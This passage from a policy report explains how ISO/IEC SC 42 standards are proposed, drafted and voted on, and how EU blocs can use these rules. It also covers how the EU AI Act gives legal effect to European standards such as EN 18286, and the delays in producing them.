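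These cases fit both readings of the programme. Zambian farmers seem to have benefited, and a country that has never written a technical standard learns a good deal by writing 30. But China also gains, because Indonesia will probably buy compatible Chinese parts for decades, and officials who work with Chinese counterparts on railways may listen to them sympathetically before an ITU vote. The figures come from the Chinese government and do not show how any partner voted.

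AI cooperation has been more about discussion so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, lists contributors from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, and from the Arab ICT Organization. In the report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), who led the programme, recommend making evaluation tools and standard methods available to more countries. The African and Arab contributors could comment on the text, but the group that wrote it came entirely from Chinese institutions. WAICO, the new China-led AI organisation, also puts training near the top of its priorities.

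Western programmes have similar aims. The EU's ARISE Plus programme helped ASEAN with standards and trade rules. ANSI and USAID, the US government's development agency, ran the Standards Alliance, which taught officials in developing countries about WTO rules and international standards. The scheme lost its main funder when the US government closed USAID in 2025. The government now places more emphasis on exporting American AI systems, which may spread American technical conventions without training people to write standards.

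The EU also openly wants political support. In its lines for Doha, it promises to coordinate with like-minded partners, "including in developing countries", and to seek broad backing across regions for its position on Russia and Belarus. European training deserves as much scrutiny as Chinese training if the concern is that training might win votes.

Researchers could separate the two readings by comparing how often a country sided with its partner before and after an agreement. Current records make this nearly impossible because ITU elects its officials by secret ballot and ISO keeps its members' votes private. A programme's design offers some clues. A scheme builds capacity if it pays a Ugandan expert to attend SC 42 for five years and lets her disagree with the funder. Capacity building is a less convincing explanation for a scheme that pays for a delegation's flights only in election years.

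## Getting a text through an ISO/IEC committee

Once a bloc has agreed on the text it wants, it has to get that text into a published standard, which takes about three years in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. The rules changed on 5 October 2026, when a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, came into force. According to a newsletter from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), SC 42's parent committee, this edition replaced the supplements that ISO, IEC and JTC 1 had added to the old rules. Older guides to the procedure are therefore wrong about several deadlines.

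### The stages and the clock

| Stage | Text | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Study or outline | An existing working group or ad hoc group | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | Outline or first draft | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Working group experts write | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | P-members and O-members comment | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
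| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Standard | ISO and IEC offices correct and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

The committee can go straight from the enquiry to publication if the vote succeeds and the text needs no technical changes.

ISO (2026) told its members in a May circular that one strict time limit would now apply to all projects after the preliminary stage. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project if it has not reached the enquiry stage by month 30 or the approval stage by month 36. A committee can request one extension of up to 12 months for an international standard.

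The enquiry vote takes 12 weeks, and the secretariat then has up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text. A project that enters the enquiry on the last permitted day, at month 30, has only about 26 weeks left, so it would miss the limit by about two weeks if it used all 28. The clock can stop while several laboratories try out a test method, which could help with standards for testing AI.

The time limit also means that opponents may be able to block a text without winning a vote, by keeping the working group arguing until month 30.

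### From an idea to an approved project

Suppose Spain wants SC 42 to write a standard format for reporting AI incidents. Its national body could start by suggesting a preliminary work item, which needs a simple majority of the P-members voting. An existing group then studies the idea, and Spain finds out who is likely to object. China's work on smart cities in JTC 1 similarly began with a study group.

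Spain could also raise the subject in the committee's planning. A proposer has to say how its project fits the committee's business plan, or explain why it doesn't. At its plenary in São Paulo in 2026, JTC 1 agreed to survey national bodies about subjects for future standards. If ten EU countries all named incident reporting, JTC 1 could hardly overlook it. At the same meeting, JTC 1 gave the lead on resource-efficient software to the subcommittee on sustainability, with SC 42 in a supporting role. A bloc therefore has to follow the parent committee too, or a subject it cares about may go to a group where it has few experts.

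For the formal proposal, Spain has to justify the project, supply a first draft or at least an outline, nominate a project leader and suggest a working group. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of those approving must also nominate experts. If Spain wins the vote but only three or four approving members nominate experts, it has two weeks to ask for a second, four-week ballot to recruit more.

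The EU could supply experts from five countries on its own, but a purely European team would make it easier for critics to describe the proposal as an export of EU law. Spain would do better to ask countries such as Japan and Kenya to help write the outline before it submits anything. Those countries would then have a reason to vote for the project and could point out early which parts would not work there.

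P-members that vote against a proposal must give a written reason, or their vote does not count. The secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good, so a single sentence is enough. P-members can also suggest a different working group in their reply. Spain should choose a group where its allies already have experienced people, because the group will control the text for most of the next two years.

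### Why the working draft matters most

The convenor of a working group judges when its experts have agreed, and the experts do not vote as countries. Ten EU states therefore cannot outvote China there, but their experts can write more of the text and answer more of the objections.

The proposer's nominee normally becomes project leader and leads discussion of the project. The committee may also appoint a project editor, who updates the draft between meetings. An editor must follow the group's instructions and set aside any national position, so she cannot add a requirement the group has rejected. But she often chooses the words when the group has agreed only on the general idea, and many of those words survive because nobody has a strong reason to change them.

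Changes also become harder as the text advances. An expert can suggest a new clause for the working draft and settle it the same afternoon. At the committee stage, she has to persuade her national body to submit it as a comment. After the final draft goes out, the rules allow no technical changes. So if Spain wants companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, it helps to have that deadline in the first draft. Opponents then have to argue for removing it, whereas Spain would otherwise have to argue for adding it, probably against people who would prefer to finish.

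A committee may limit how many experts each P-member sends to a working group, which gives a bloc an advantage because its countries are separate members. With a limit of three, 11 EU states could send 33 experts, while China could send three. The European Commission could appoint additional experts because it is a category A liaison.

Nominated experts also have to participate. ISO and IEC require convenors to report experts who are persistently inactive. If the national body gives no satisfactory answer, the expert loses her place, and that body cannot nominate her to the group again for a year. A convenor may invite an outside specialist to no more than two meetings.

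### Comments on the committee draft

When the working group agrees on a text, the secretariat sends it to all the committee's members. This is the main opportunity for national comments. The committee must respond to every comment but may reject any of them.

Within four weeks of the deadline, the secretariat compiles the comments and proposes what to do next. It can send the draft to a meeting, circulate a revised version or move it to the enquiry stage. If two P-members object to either of the last two options within eight weeks, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. Any two EU states can therefore slow down a text they consider unready.

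The chair can also skip the committee stage after consulting the secretariat and the project leader or convenor. The rules discourage this if it could harm consensus or quality. A country with nobody in the working group may not hear of the plan in time to object, and would first see the text when it had to vote on it.

The chair also decides whether the members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if it is raised at a minuted meeting and maintained by an important part of those interests. Spain should therefore state its objection aloud, check that the minutes include it, and ask other countries to do the same. Even then, the chair only has to try to resolve the disagreement in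 good faith. If consensus remains in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it.

The rules also limit how a bloc coordinates. While members are commenting or voting on a draft, they may not discuss it formally at official meetings or share their positions through ISO and IEC's online tools. EU states therefore have to agree on a position beforehand or elsewhere, such as alongside meetings of JTC 21, the European AI committee. They also cannot put public pressure on an opponent by revealing what its delegates said, because participants may not comment publicly on one another's positions.

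### What the officers control

The secretariat exerts most of its influence through timing and paperwork. It must circulate a draft agenda 16 weeks before a face-to-face committee meeting. Members must submit new items and documents at least six weeks before the meeting, and the agenda becomes final four weeks before it. For working groups, the equivalent deadlines are six, three and two weeks. A committee can still consider a late document if all the P-members present agree, so a single delegation can block it. The deadlines protect small delegations from surprises, but they also put a bloc at a disadvantage if it takes too long to approve its own paper.

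The secretariat also drafts the minutes and resolutions. Neither the secretariat nor the chair can approve a standard against the members' votes, but they have some discretion after a ballot. If an enquiry draft passes with comments that require technical changes, the chair can send the revised text to the final ballot or hold one more enquiry vote.

A P-member can appeal an SC 42 decision to JTC 1 within eight weeks. Appeals are a poor way to reopen an argument about wording, because an appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or a risk to ISO's or IEC's reputation, and work on the text continues during the appeal, up to and including the final ballot.

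A bloc can exert more direct influence through elections for these posts. ANSI will nominate SC 42's next chair, and the search starts 12 months before the current term ends in December 2027. The nominee needs two-thirds of the votes in JTC 1. If all 25 of its P-members voted, nine could block the nominee, and ten are from EU states. Those ten would probably gain more by suggesting a candidate to ANSI before it chooses. They could also ask for a vice-chair, which the new rules allow, but a vice-chair has no right to succeed the chair.

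Convenors need less support to be elected. Before each three-year term, the committee must keep nominations open for at least six weeks. If several people stand, the one with the most votes wins, even without a majority. A bloc that agrees on one candidate can therefore win if two rivals split the other votes.

### Counting the votes

Enquiry drafts and final drafts must each pass two tests. At least two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Votes from national bodies outside the committee count only in the second test, and abstentions are excluded from both.

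If 40 P-members vote and nobody else does, the first test requires 27 approvals. But 27 approvals would leave 13 negative votes, and 11 are enough to fail the second test, so the text needs 30 approvals, or three for every vote against it.

The two-thirds test matters more when outsiders take part, because their votes cannot get a text approved if more than a third of the voting P-members reject it. If 26 P-members approve a text, 14 reject it and 20 outside bodies approve it, only 23% of the 60 votes are negative, but the text still fails because 65% of the P-members supported it, which is less than two-thirds.

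A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. If 11 of 40 countries vote against a draft and two of them send none, the count becomes nine negatives out of 38, or 24%, and the draft passes because it is under the 25% limit. A bloc that plans to vote against a text should check that every member has sent technical comments with its vote.

On the early SC 42 list, 11 of the 22 P-members were from countries now in the EU. If all 22 voted, six negative votes could defeat a text, so those 11 could have blocked one even if only six of them voted against it.

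SC 42 now has 49 P-members, so defeating a text takes 13 negative votes if they all vote and nobody else does. The original 11 EU members would fall two short. The committee has gained 27 members since the early list, and it is unclear how many of them are European. If the EU now has 13 votes, it can defeat a text on its own only if all 13 vote against it, because a text with 12 votes against and 37 in favour passes.

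EU and EEA states outside the committee can change this result, because they may also vote on enquiry and final drafts. If all 27 EU states voted against a text, it would need 81 approvals from elsewhere to pass the second test. If Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also opposed it, it would need 90. SC 42 has only 75 participating and observing members, so these states could almost certainly block an international standard by voting together. But if the EU split 14 to 13 against the text, it could pass with 29 approvals from other countries, provided it also met the two-thirds test.

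The committee can publish other kinds of document under different rules. The table assumes that all 49 P-members vote and no outside body does.

| Ballot | Rule | Negatives that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| New project | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from five | 17 |
| Enquiry draft or final draft | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes negative | 13 |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 17 |
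| Publicly available specification or technical report | Simple majority of P-members voting | 25 |

Europe's power to block is therefore greatest for full international standards, where it can call on states outside the committee. It is much weaker for the quicker documents, on which only P-members' votes count. The EU also cannot approve a new project alone. It has 13 votes and would need 20 partners to reach the required 33.

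The best-known use of the two tests came in September 2007, when national bodies voted on Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. Only 53% of the P-members' votes were in favour, and 26% of all votes were against, so the draft failed both tests. Several countries changed their votes after a meeting to deal with the comments, and by the end of March 2008 the figures were 75% and 14%, so the draft passed. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. The negative votes delayed the standard by about seven months and led to changes in the text.

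### Why blocs rarely vote a text down

Most disputes end before the ballot. A chair is supposed to start the enquiry ballot only once the P-members have reached consensus, so by then the working group has usually dealt with a large bloc's main objections. If it hasn't, the bloc has probably failed to persuade anyone else.

Countries that defeat a text can also hurt themselves. The EU needs AI standards to support its own law, and a failed draft leaves a gap that ITU or an industry group may fill with a standard the EU likes even less. Other countries would also remember the vote the next time the EU needed 20 partners.

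A defeated text can also come back. The chair can circulate a revised enquiry draft for an eight-week vote, return the text to the committee stage or turn it into a draft technical specification. Thirteen EU votes could block the international standard but not a technical specification with almost the same content. The rules allow competing technical specifications, so the EU could respond with its own, but companies would then have two documents to choose from and no agreed standard.

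The ability to block is still useful in negotiations because other delegations may accept a change to avoid a close vote. The committee must make every attempt to resolve negative votes. A national body is not allowed to make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text, so a bloc with a serious objection has to vote no and explain what would satisfy it. This works best if the bloc asks for one or two specific changes, because the working group can't tell from a list of 40 complaints which ones would change the vote.

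### How strong delegations prepare

A finished draft is probably the most useful thing a delegation can bring. Britain's national information security standard, BS 7799, became an international standard, ISO/IEC 17799, in 2000, and the second part of BS 7799 became the basis for ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. Britain had already debated and used the text for years, so other countries had something concrete to amend. Chinese experts have prepared similarly by working simultaneously on national and SC 42 documents about the risks of generative AI.

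Under the new rules, a P-member can propose that the committee adopt a finished document from any source, if the organisation that published it agrees. If the proposal wins a two-thirds majority in a four-week committee ballot, the text can go straight to the 12-week enquiry. ISO introduced this process to replace the older fast-track routes. The adoption ends if comments show that the text needs immediate changes, which is a serious drawback for contested subjects. The document can then continue only through the normal stages, and only if the proposer chose that option at the start. A bloc should use the new process for a text that other regions have already tested, and the slower normal stages if it expects a real negotiation.

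A country also needs to edit its draft before submitting it internationally. ISO/IEC tell committees to avoid favouring one region's requirements when other regions have different needs and, where possible, to describe the result a product must achieve rather than its design. They allow a limited number of options for differences between markets, including differences in law. If Spain copied an article of the EU AI Act into its draft, other countries could object that it belonged in European law. They would more easily accept a neutral requirement to record what happened, who was harmed and which model version was in use, and this would still help European regulators. Spain could then ask for an optional deadline for countries whose laws set one.

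Hosting meetings gives a country more modest benefits. More of its experts can attend without paying for flights, and its officials get to know the other delegates. China hosted SC 42's first meeting, and Brazil's national body and the internet organisation NIC.br hosted JTC 1 in São Paulo. But the secretariat still sets the agenda, and the host may not charge for attendance. Remote participation has further reduced the advantage. At a workshop that JTC 1's security subcommittee held beside its Nuremberg plenary in March 2026, 62 of the 90 participants joined online, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

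Continuity matters more. A project can last four years with its extension, longer than many research grants. If Spain replaces its expert halfway through, the newcomer won't know why the group rejected an earlier definition or which delegate agreed to a compromise over dinner. A bloc could pay for an expert and a deputy on each project, with the deputy attending from the beginning, and keep both on for the next project.

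Delegates also need to know the rules. Japan's national body and the Japanese Standards Association (JISC/JSA, 2026) prepared slides on the 2026 changes under a contract with the economy ministry. The slides present the new deadlines and appointment procedures alongside explanations in Japanese. EU national bodies could share one such guide instead of each training its experts separately.

### How texts fail, and the early signs

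The first problem is usually a shortage of experts. Countries may vote for an idea they like and assume that somebody else will do the work. A second ballot to find experts and a draft that only the project leader edits are both clear warning signs. If the working group later drops below the required number of countries, the convenor has to tell the secretariat, which then calls for more experts. If that fails, the project needs special permission to continue.

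If a country sends comments after the enquiry closes, they must wait for the standard's next review, up to five years after publication, unless the committee starts a revision sooner. Technical comments on a final draft that passes are also held until then. When a delegation first raises its main objection at the enquiry, the cause is often within the country's control: nobody joined the working group, or the ministry saw the text only when the vote was due.

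A working group can also weaken a requirement without deleting it. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If the working group changes "shall report within 72 hours" to "should report promptly", a company can ignore the sentence and still claim to follow the standard. A bloc should compare these verbs in every draft and watch for requirements that move into a note or an informative annex. Turning the whole project into a technical report weakens the text most, because a technical report can contain neither requirements nor recommendations. Spain might accept a weaker verb to win broader support, but it should not count the clause as a success merely because the standard still covers the subject.

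Some projects run out of time. Even with a single committee draft, the consultation, the compilation of comments and the preparation of the enquiry text can take up to 36 weeks. That leaves less than 22 months before the month-30 limit for writing the draft and settling disputes, and each further committee draft takes at least eight more weeks. A project with no committee draft after 20 months is therefore in danger of missing that limit. Its supporters can drop the most disputed clauses, ask for the extension or publish a technical specification while they keep negotiating. They need to choose before the deadline, because a project that misses it is cancelled automatically and a new one would have to begin with another proposal ballot.

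## Using regional law and regional standards as leverage

The EU can decide alone what companies must do to sell AI in Europe, even though it does not have enough votes to start a project in SC 42 on its own. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to every company that puts a high-risk AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a European standard is the easiest way to comply, foreign companies have a reason to follow it. They may then support similar wording in ISO and IEC, because one process for all their markets costs less than two.

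### How a European standard gets its legal effect

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models have separate rules. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The act leaves most of the technical detail to standards.

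In May 2023, before the act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply that detail. It updated the request in 2025, and the current version is M/613. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data governance, cybersecurity and quality management. JTC 21 drafts the standards and the national bodies vote on them.

The Commission then checks whether each finished standard reflects the act. Independent consultants usually do this work, but the Commission does it itself for AI, according to Hennessy and Mügge. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which are listed in the standard's Annex ZA.

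CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to be published. The Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

Companies may ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance in another way, so the standard's influence depends on how much trouble it saves them. Sweden's National Board of Trade says in *Common Specifications* that companies without a harmonised standard often have to pay for an outside assessment. The saving is smaller for much AI software. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) that most providers of systems on the act's own list of high-risk uses can certify themselves. The main exception is remote biometric identification. AI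 in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, goes through the existing checks for those products. A hiring-software company would therefore gain legal certainty from EN 18286 but might not save an auditor's fee.

The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also reaches beyond the EU. It is tailored both to European providers and to providers outside the EU that sell there or plan to. CEN and CENELEC have members in seven non-EU countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, all of whom must publish the text as a national standard.

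Evidence that foreign companies bring European texts into ISO and IEC is harder to find. Hennessy and Mügge's best example is the idea of "trustworthy AI", which an EU expert group promoted in 2019 and which then appeared in OECD recommendations and an ISO/IEC technical report. That happened before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it shows that the EU can persuade others but is weak evidence about the leverage of its law.

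### Adopt, adapt or write

Two agreements connect European and international standards. The Vienna Agreement links CEN to ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement, which took its current form in 2016, links CENELEC to IEC. Both are meant to prevent two committees from writing the same standard, and they allow a single text to go through European and international approval at the same time. Under these agreements, JTC 21 can adopt an international text unchanged, adapt it, or write its own.

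Adopting a text takes the least work and gives companies one document for every market. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, is one such joint text. Lewis and colleagues note that JTC 21 could also adopt SC 42's guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894. They warn that small firms and civil society groups, which already struggle to be heard in JTC 21, would have even less influence over a text from a global committee.

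Adapting a text keeps most of the international wording and adds what European law requires. This is sometimes hard to distinguish from writing a new text. Hennessy and Mügge describe the quality management standard, EN 18286, as building on ISO/IEC 42001, while Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls it home-grown. Writing a new text gives JTC 21 the most control. It can also be faster when the international committee is slow. Smith reports that EN 18286 overtook the joint text on logging and reached public consultation first.

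JTC 21 uses all these routes. In November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 JTC 21 projects, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. About 20 of SC 42's 82 published or planned documents overlapped with the European programme.

A copyright dispute has made adopting ISO/IEC standards less useful. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards. ISO and IEC sued the Commission. Kommerskollegium's brief, which predates the Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation, reports that nobody had submitted a harmonised standard based on an ISO/IEC text for citation since the ruling. JTC 21 could still adopt such a text, but following it would not give companies a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 therefore has a reason to write its own standards even when the international one is good enough.

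The Commission can also try to change an international text before JTC 21 has to choose. Hennessy and Mügge understand that Commission officials have objected to drafts in JTC 21 and SC 42 that conflicted with the AI Act. Their evidence comes from a few confidential interviews and a campaign group's report, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether it works.

### Risk to the company or risk to people

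ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both require policies, assigned responsibilities, trained staff and regular reviews. They differ in scope, since ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI in general, while EN 18286 covers whether each of a provider's systems complies with the AI Act. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, compare the two standards with the quality management duties in Article 17 of the act. They work for BSI, the British standards body, which sells training and certification in this field.

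| Duty under the AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan how to comply with the act | No equivalent | Required |
| Check and test the design | Covers the organisation's processes | Required for each AI system |
| Manage data | Controls that the company selects | Required procedures |
| Monitor systems after sale | Reviews the organisation's performance | Required for each AI system |
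| Report serious incidents to authorities | No equivalent | Required |
| Communicate with regulators | No equivalent | Required |

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has done much of the organisational work for EN 18286 but lacks most of the evidence about individual products.

International and European standards differ more sharply on risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. For a company, those objectives may include profit and reputation. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations".

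Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and tends to put qualified older people near the bottom. Under the ISO approach, the company might estimate the cost of lawsuits and lost customers, buy insurance, and accept the remaining risk. Under the European draft, it would have to treat the biased ranking as a hazard, estimate how likely and how serious the harm to applicants is, reduce it, test the result, and keep records on file. Insurance would not count as a solution, because the applicants would still miss out on interviews.

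This example exaggerates the contrast a little. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI could affect individuals and society, so a careful company might fix the ranking anyway. The European draft also requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without setting the acceptable level itself, so two companies could choose different limits for the same bias.

JTC 21 experts told Hennessy and Mügge that ISO's definition of risk was inadequate for the AI Act. The European draft instead borrows definitions from ISO's own product-safety documents, including ISO 14971 on medical devices. European experts could therefore propose that SC 42 treat AI more like a medical device, an approach ISO members already know, without presenting it as an export of EU law.

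EN 18286 would be harder to export because it defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. Naderi and colleagues estimated that, for a provider whose systems are not high-risk, about 47% of the clauses could apply as written, 37% would need reinterpretation, and 16% would lose their meaning, including those on technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The estimate concerns companies, but a country without a law like the AI Act would face a similar problem. The clauses that are easiest to apply elsewhere are largely those that resemble ISO/IEC 42001, so an ISO version might lose much of what distinguishes the European standard.

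### A Chinese-led standard in Europe

The agreements also bring international standards into Europe. ISO/IEC 5259-4 describes a process for checking and improving the quality of data used in machine learning. Chinese experts led its drafting in SC 42. On 24 November 2026 SAMR, the Chinese agency responsible for standards, announced that Europe had adopted it.

Press reports differ on who adopted the standard. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that the EU adopted it and that it will serve as an important technical basis for assessing compliance with European requirements. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc gia tăng ảnh hưởng trong cuộc chơi tiêu chuẩn AI*, a Vietnamese article on the same announcement, reports that European standards bodies adopted it. Neither report quotes CEN or CENELEC, gives a European reference number or mentions the Official Journal.

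If CEN and CENELEC adopted the Chinese-led text, their members must publish it as a national standard, which companies may choose to use. Only a citation in the Official Journal would give those companies a presumption of conformity. A citation seems unlikely because of the copyright dispute over ISO/IEC texts and because JTC 21 is writing its own standard, prEN 18284, for the act's rules on data. The text is therefore probably a voluntary European standard with no special legal effect.

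ISO/IEC 5259-4 could still gain legal effect indirectly. A harmonised standard can require its users to follow parts of another document, as the European draft on risk management does with JTC 21's draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the final version of prEN 18284 did the same with ISO/IEC 5259-4, companies would have to follow the relevant parts to benefit from the presumption of conformity, and SAMR's description would be accurate.

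The case shows the value of leading an international project. China has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, but a text whose drafting it led can become a national standard in 34 European countries. The adoption would not show that China had imposed its preferences on Europe, because European national bodies had many more votes than China in SC 42 and could comment on every draft.

China is also promoting its domestic standards directly. It has published translations of 15 national AI standards and plans to translate 78 more into 12 languages, according to Báo Mới. The translations create no legal duty abroad, but a government that needs a standard quickly can copy them.

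### Missed deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. JTC 21 missed that deadline, and the updated request moved it to August 2026. Many duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin that month, which would have left companies almost no time to apply the standards.

Part of the delay came from disagreement over the drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation reports in CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* that the texts on risk and quality management went to an internal ballot in June 2025 and drew many comments.

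In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Working groups would then give final comments on each draft before a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone can comment. If the vote succeeded, CEN and CENELEC would publish the text without the usual second vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

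Critics objected that the measures gave too much power to a few people. Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented and report that American and European national bodies raised concerns. Hennessy and Mügge also suggest that the Commission went well beyond its remit if it pressed for the change. CEN and CENELEC replied that the change was temporary and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

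ISO and IEC also let a text skip the second vote and go from enquiry straight to publication, but only if it needs no technical changes. The European shortcut is looser because it defers any comments from the enquiry to the next version. A national body that votes yes and asks for a correction could therefore see the uncorrected text published and cited in law.

The table gives the latest reported stage of JTC 21's main texts. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

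| Text | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry, May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft, early 2026 |
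| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft, early 2026 |

The last four entries come from *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), and those drafts have probably progressed since then. The timetable has slipped. The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, was due to enter enquiry in August 2025 but did so more than eight months late, according to its iTeh Standards catalogue entry.

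In June 2026 the European Parliament and Council (2026) approved changes to the AI Act that delayed its duties for high-risk AI. The duties for systems on the act's own high-risk list, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products that other EU laws regulate now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

### Does lateness weaken the leverage?

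For companies that sell in Europe, the delay probably makes little difference in the long run. They will still have to comply, and only European standards are likely to give them a presumption of conformity. The delay also leaves them more than 13 months to prepare between the citation of EN 18286 and the first high-risk duties. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and takes as long as EN 18286 did to be cited, they will have about seven months to apply it.

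The delay has done more harm to the EU's influence in ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, almost three years before the Official Journal cited its European counterpart. In that time, companies built their procedures around it, auditors learned to certify companies against it, and governments could refer to it in their own rules. EN 18286 now has an annex that matches its clauses to those of 42001, which helps companies but also makes the international standard the starting point. European experts who want to change 42001 will have to persuade people who have already paid to implement it.

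Postponing the duties also makes the law a weaker threat. A foreign company that expected to comply in August 2026 had good reason to send people to standards meetings, but after one postponement it may hope for another. Other delegations in SC 42 may be less willing to accept European wording to meet a market requirement that has not yet taken effect.

A standard that is finished late can still be out of date. Nannini and colleagues studied how the drafts apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision by using tools such as email and databases. They found that recent research on attacks against agents came too late to be included in the cybersecurity draft as it stood in January 2026. Other countries would have less reason to copy a standard that already needed revision, although JTC 21 could have added the research after the enquiry.

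The EU could regain some influence by offering its finished texts to SC 42. If enough P-members supported it, a JTC 21 document could go straight to an international enquiry under ISO and IEC's new adoption process. The risk management draft would be a better candidate than EN 18286 because its method of identifying and reducing harm depends less on the details of European law.

### Fragmentation and trade rules

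The most common criticism of separate European standards is that they split the market. A company might need a 42001 certificate for customers in Japan and EN 18286 for regulators in Europe, with separate documents and audits for each. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, which could leave Europe with fewer suppliers.

In an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Peter Brown argues that standards written only to implement a regulation create "walled gardens", and that abandoning consensus could put Europe in conflict with WTO guidelines. He also reports a complaint that Europeans get "two bites at the cherry" because their national bodies vote in both SC 42 and JTC 21, while American and Asian bodies have no vote on European standards that affect their companies.

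That complaint describes the votes fairly, although foreign companies can often argue their case through European subsidiaries. Brown is also right that the EU's choices have consequences abroad. He reports that SC 42 paused its parallel development of standards with JTC 21 after the October 2025 decision, and he warns that China could use European arguments to defend its own national standards. Some cooperation seems to have continued, because Nannini and colleagues still listed two joint drafts with ISO and IEC in early 2026, one on logging and one on evaluating language systems.

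European officials and standards bodies have two main replies. The first, made in an article in the policy magazine The European Files, is that long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC are meant to keep texts consistent and prevent duplication. This reply is weaker while parallel work is paused and ISO/IEC texts cannot easily obtain legal effect in Europe. It also doesn't address the objection that JTC 21 wrote its most important standards itself.

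The second reply is that the international standards do not meet the aims of the AI Act, which a standard must do before the Commission can cite it. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does not require organisations to report serious incidents. The WTO's TBT Agreement lets both governments and standards bodies depart from an international standard in some cases, such as when it gives too little protection. The EU therefore has a good defence of its quality and risk management standards. Its defence would be weaker if JTC 21 replaced an international standard on a neutral subject, such as a log format, mainly because of the copyright dispute.

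### Common specifications as the fallback

If JTC 21 does not deliver a suitable standard, the Commission can set the technical requirements itself in common specifications. Companies that follow these get the same presumption of conformity as they would under a harmonised standard. The AI Act allows common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or do too little to protect fundamental rights. JTC 21 missed the August 2026 deadline for most of its texts, so the Commission may already have grounds to act.

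The possibility that the Commission will write its own text gives it some influence over JTC 21's negotiations. A company that keeps objecting to a draft has a reason to compromise, because it might otherwise end up with a Commission text on which it would have no vote. The threat is credible only if the Commission can produce a better text faster, but it relies heavily on outside experts for technical work.

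Kommerskollegium wants to limit common specifications to well-defined exceptional cases. Ten EU laws on particular products already allow them, and the Commission proposed adding them to 16 more. The brief warns that the proposal did not clearly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. It is also unclear who would draft the specifications, or whether small firms and consumer groups would have any say. The Commission could face another copyright claim if it copied ISO or IEC wording into a free legal text, but avoiding that wording would move European requirements further from the international ones.

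Common specifications would also do little for Europe's influence abroad. EN 18286 has the support of national bodies that also sit in SC 42, where their experts can explain and defend its clauses. A common specification would lack this support, and other countries could more easily dismiss it as European legislation.

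## What standards for testing frontier AI contain and who writes them

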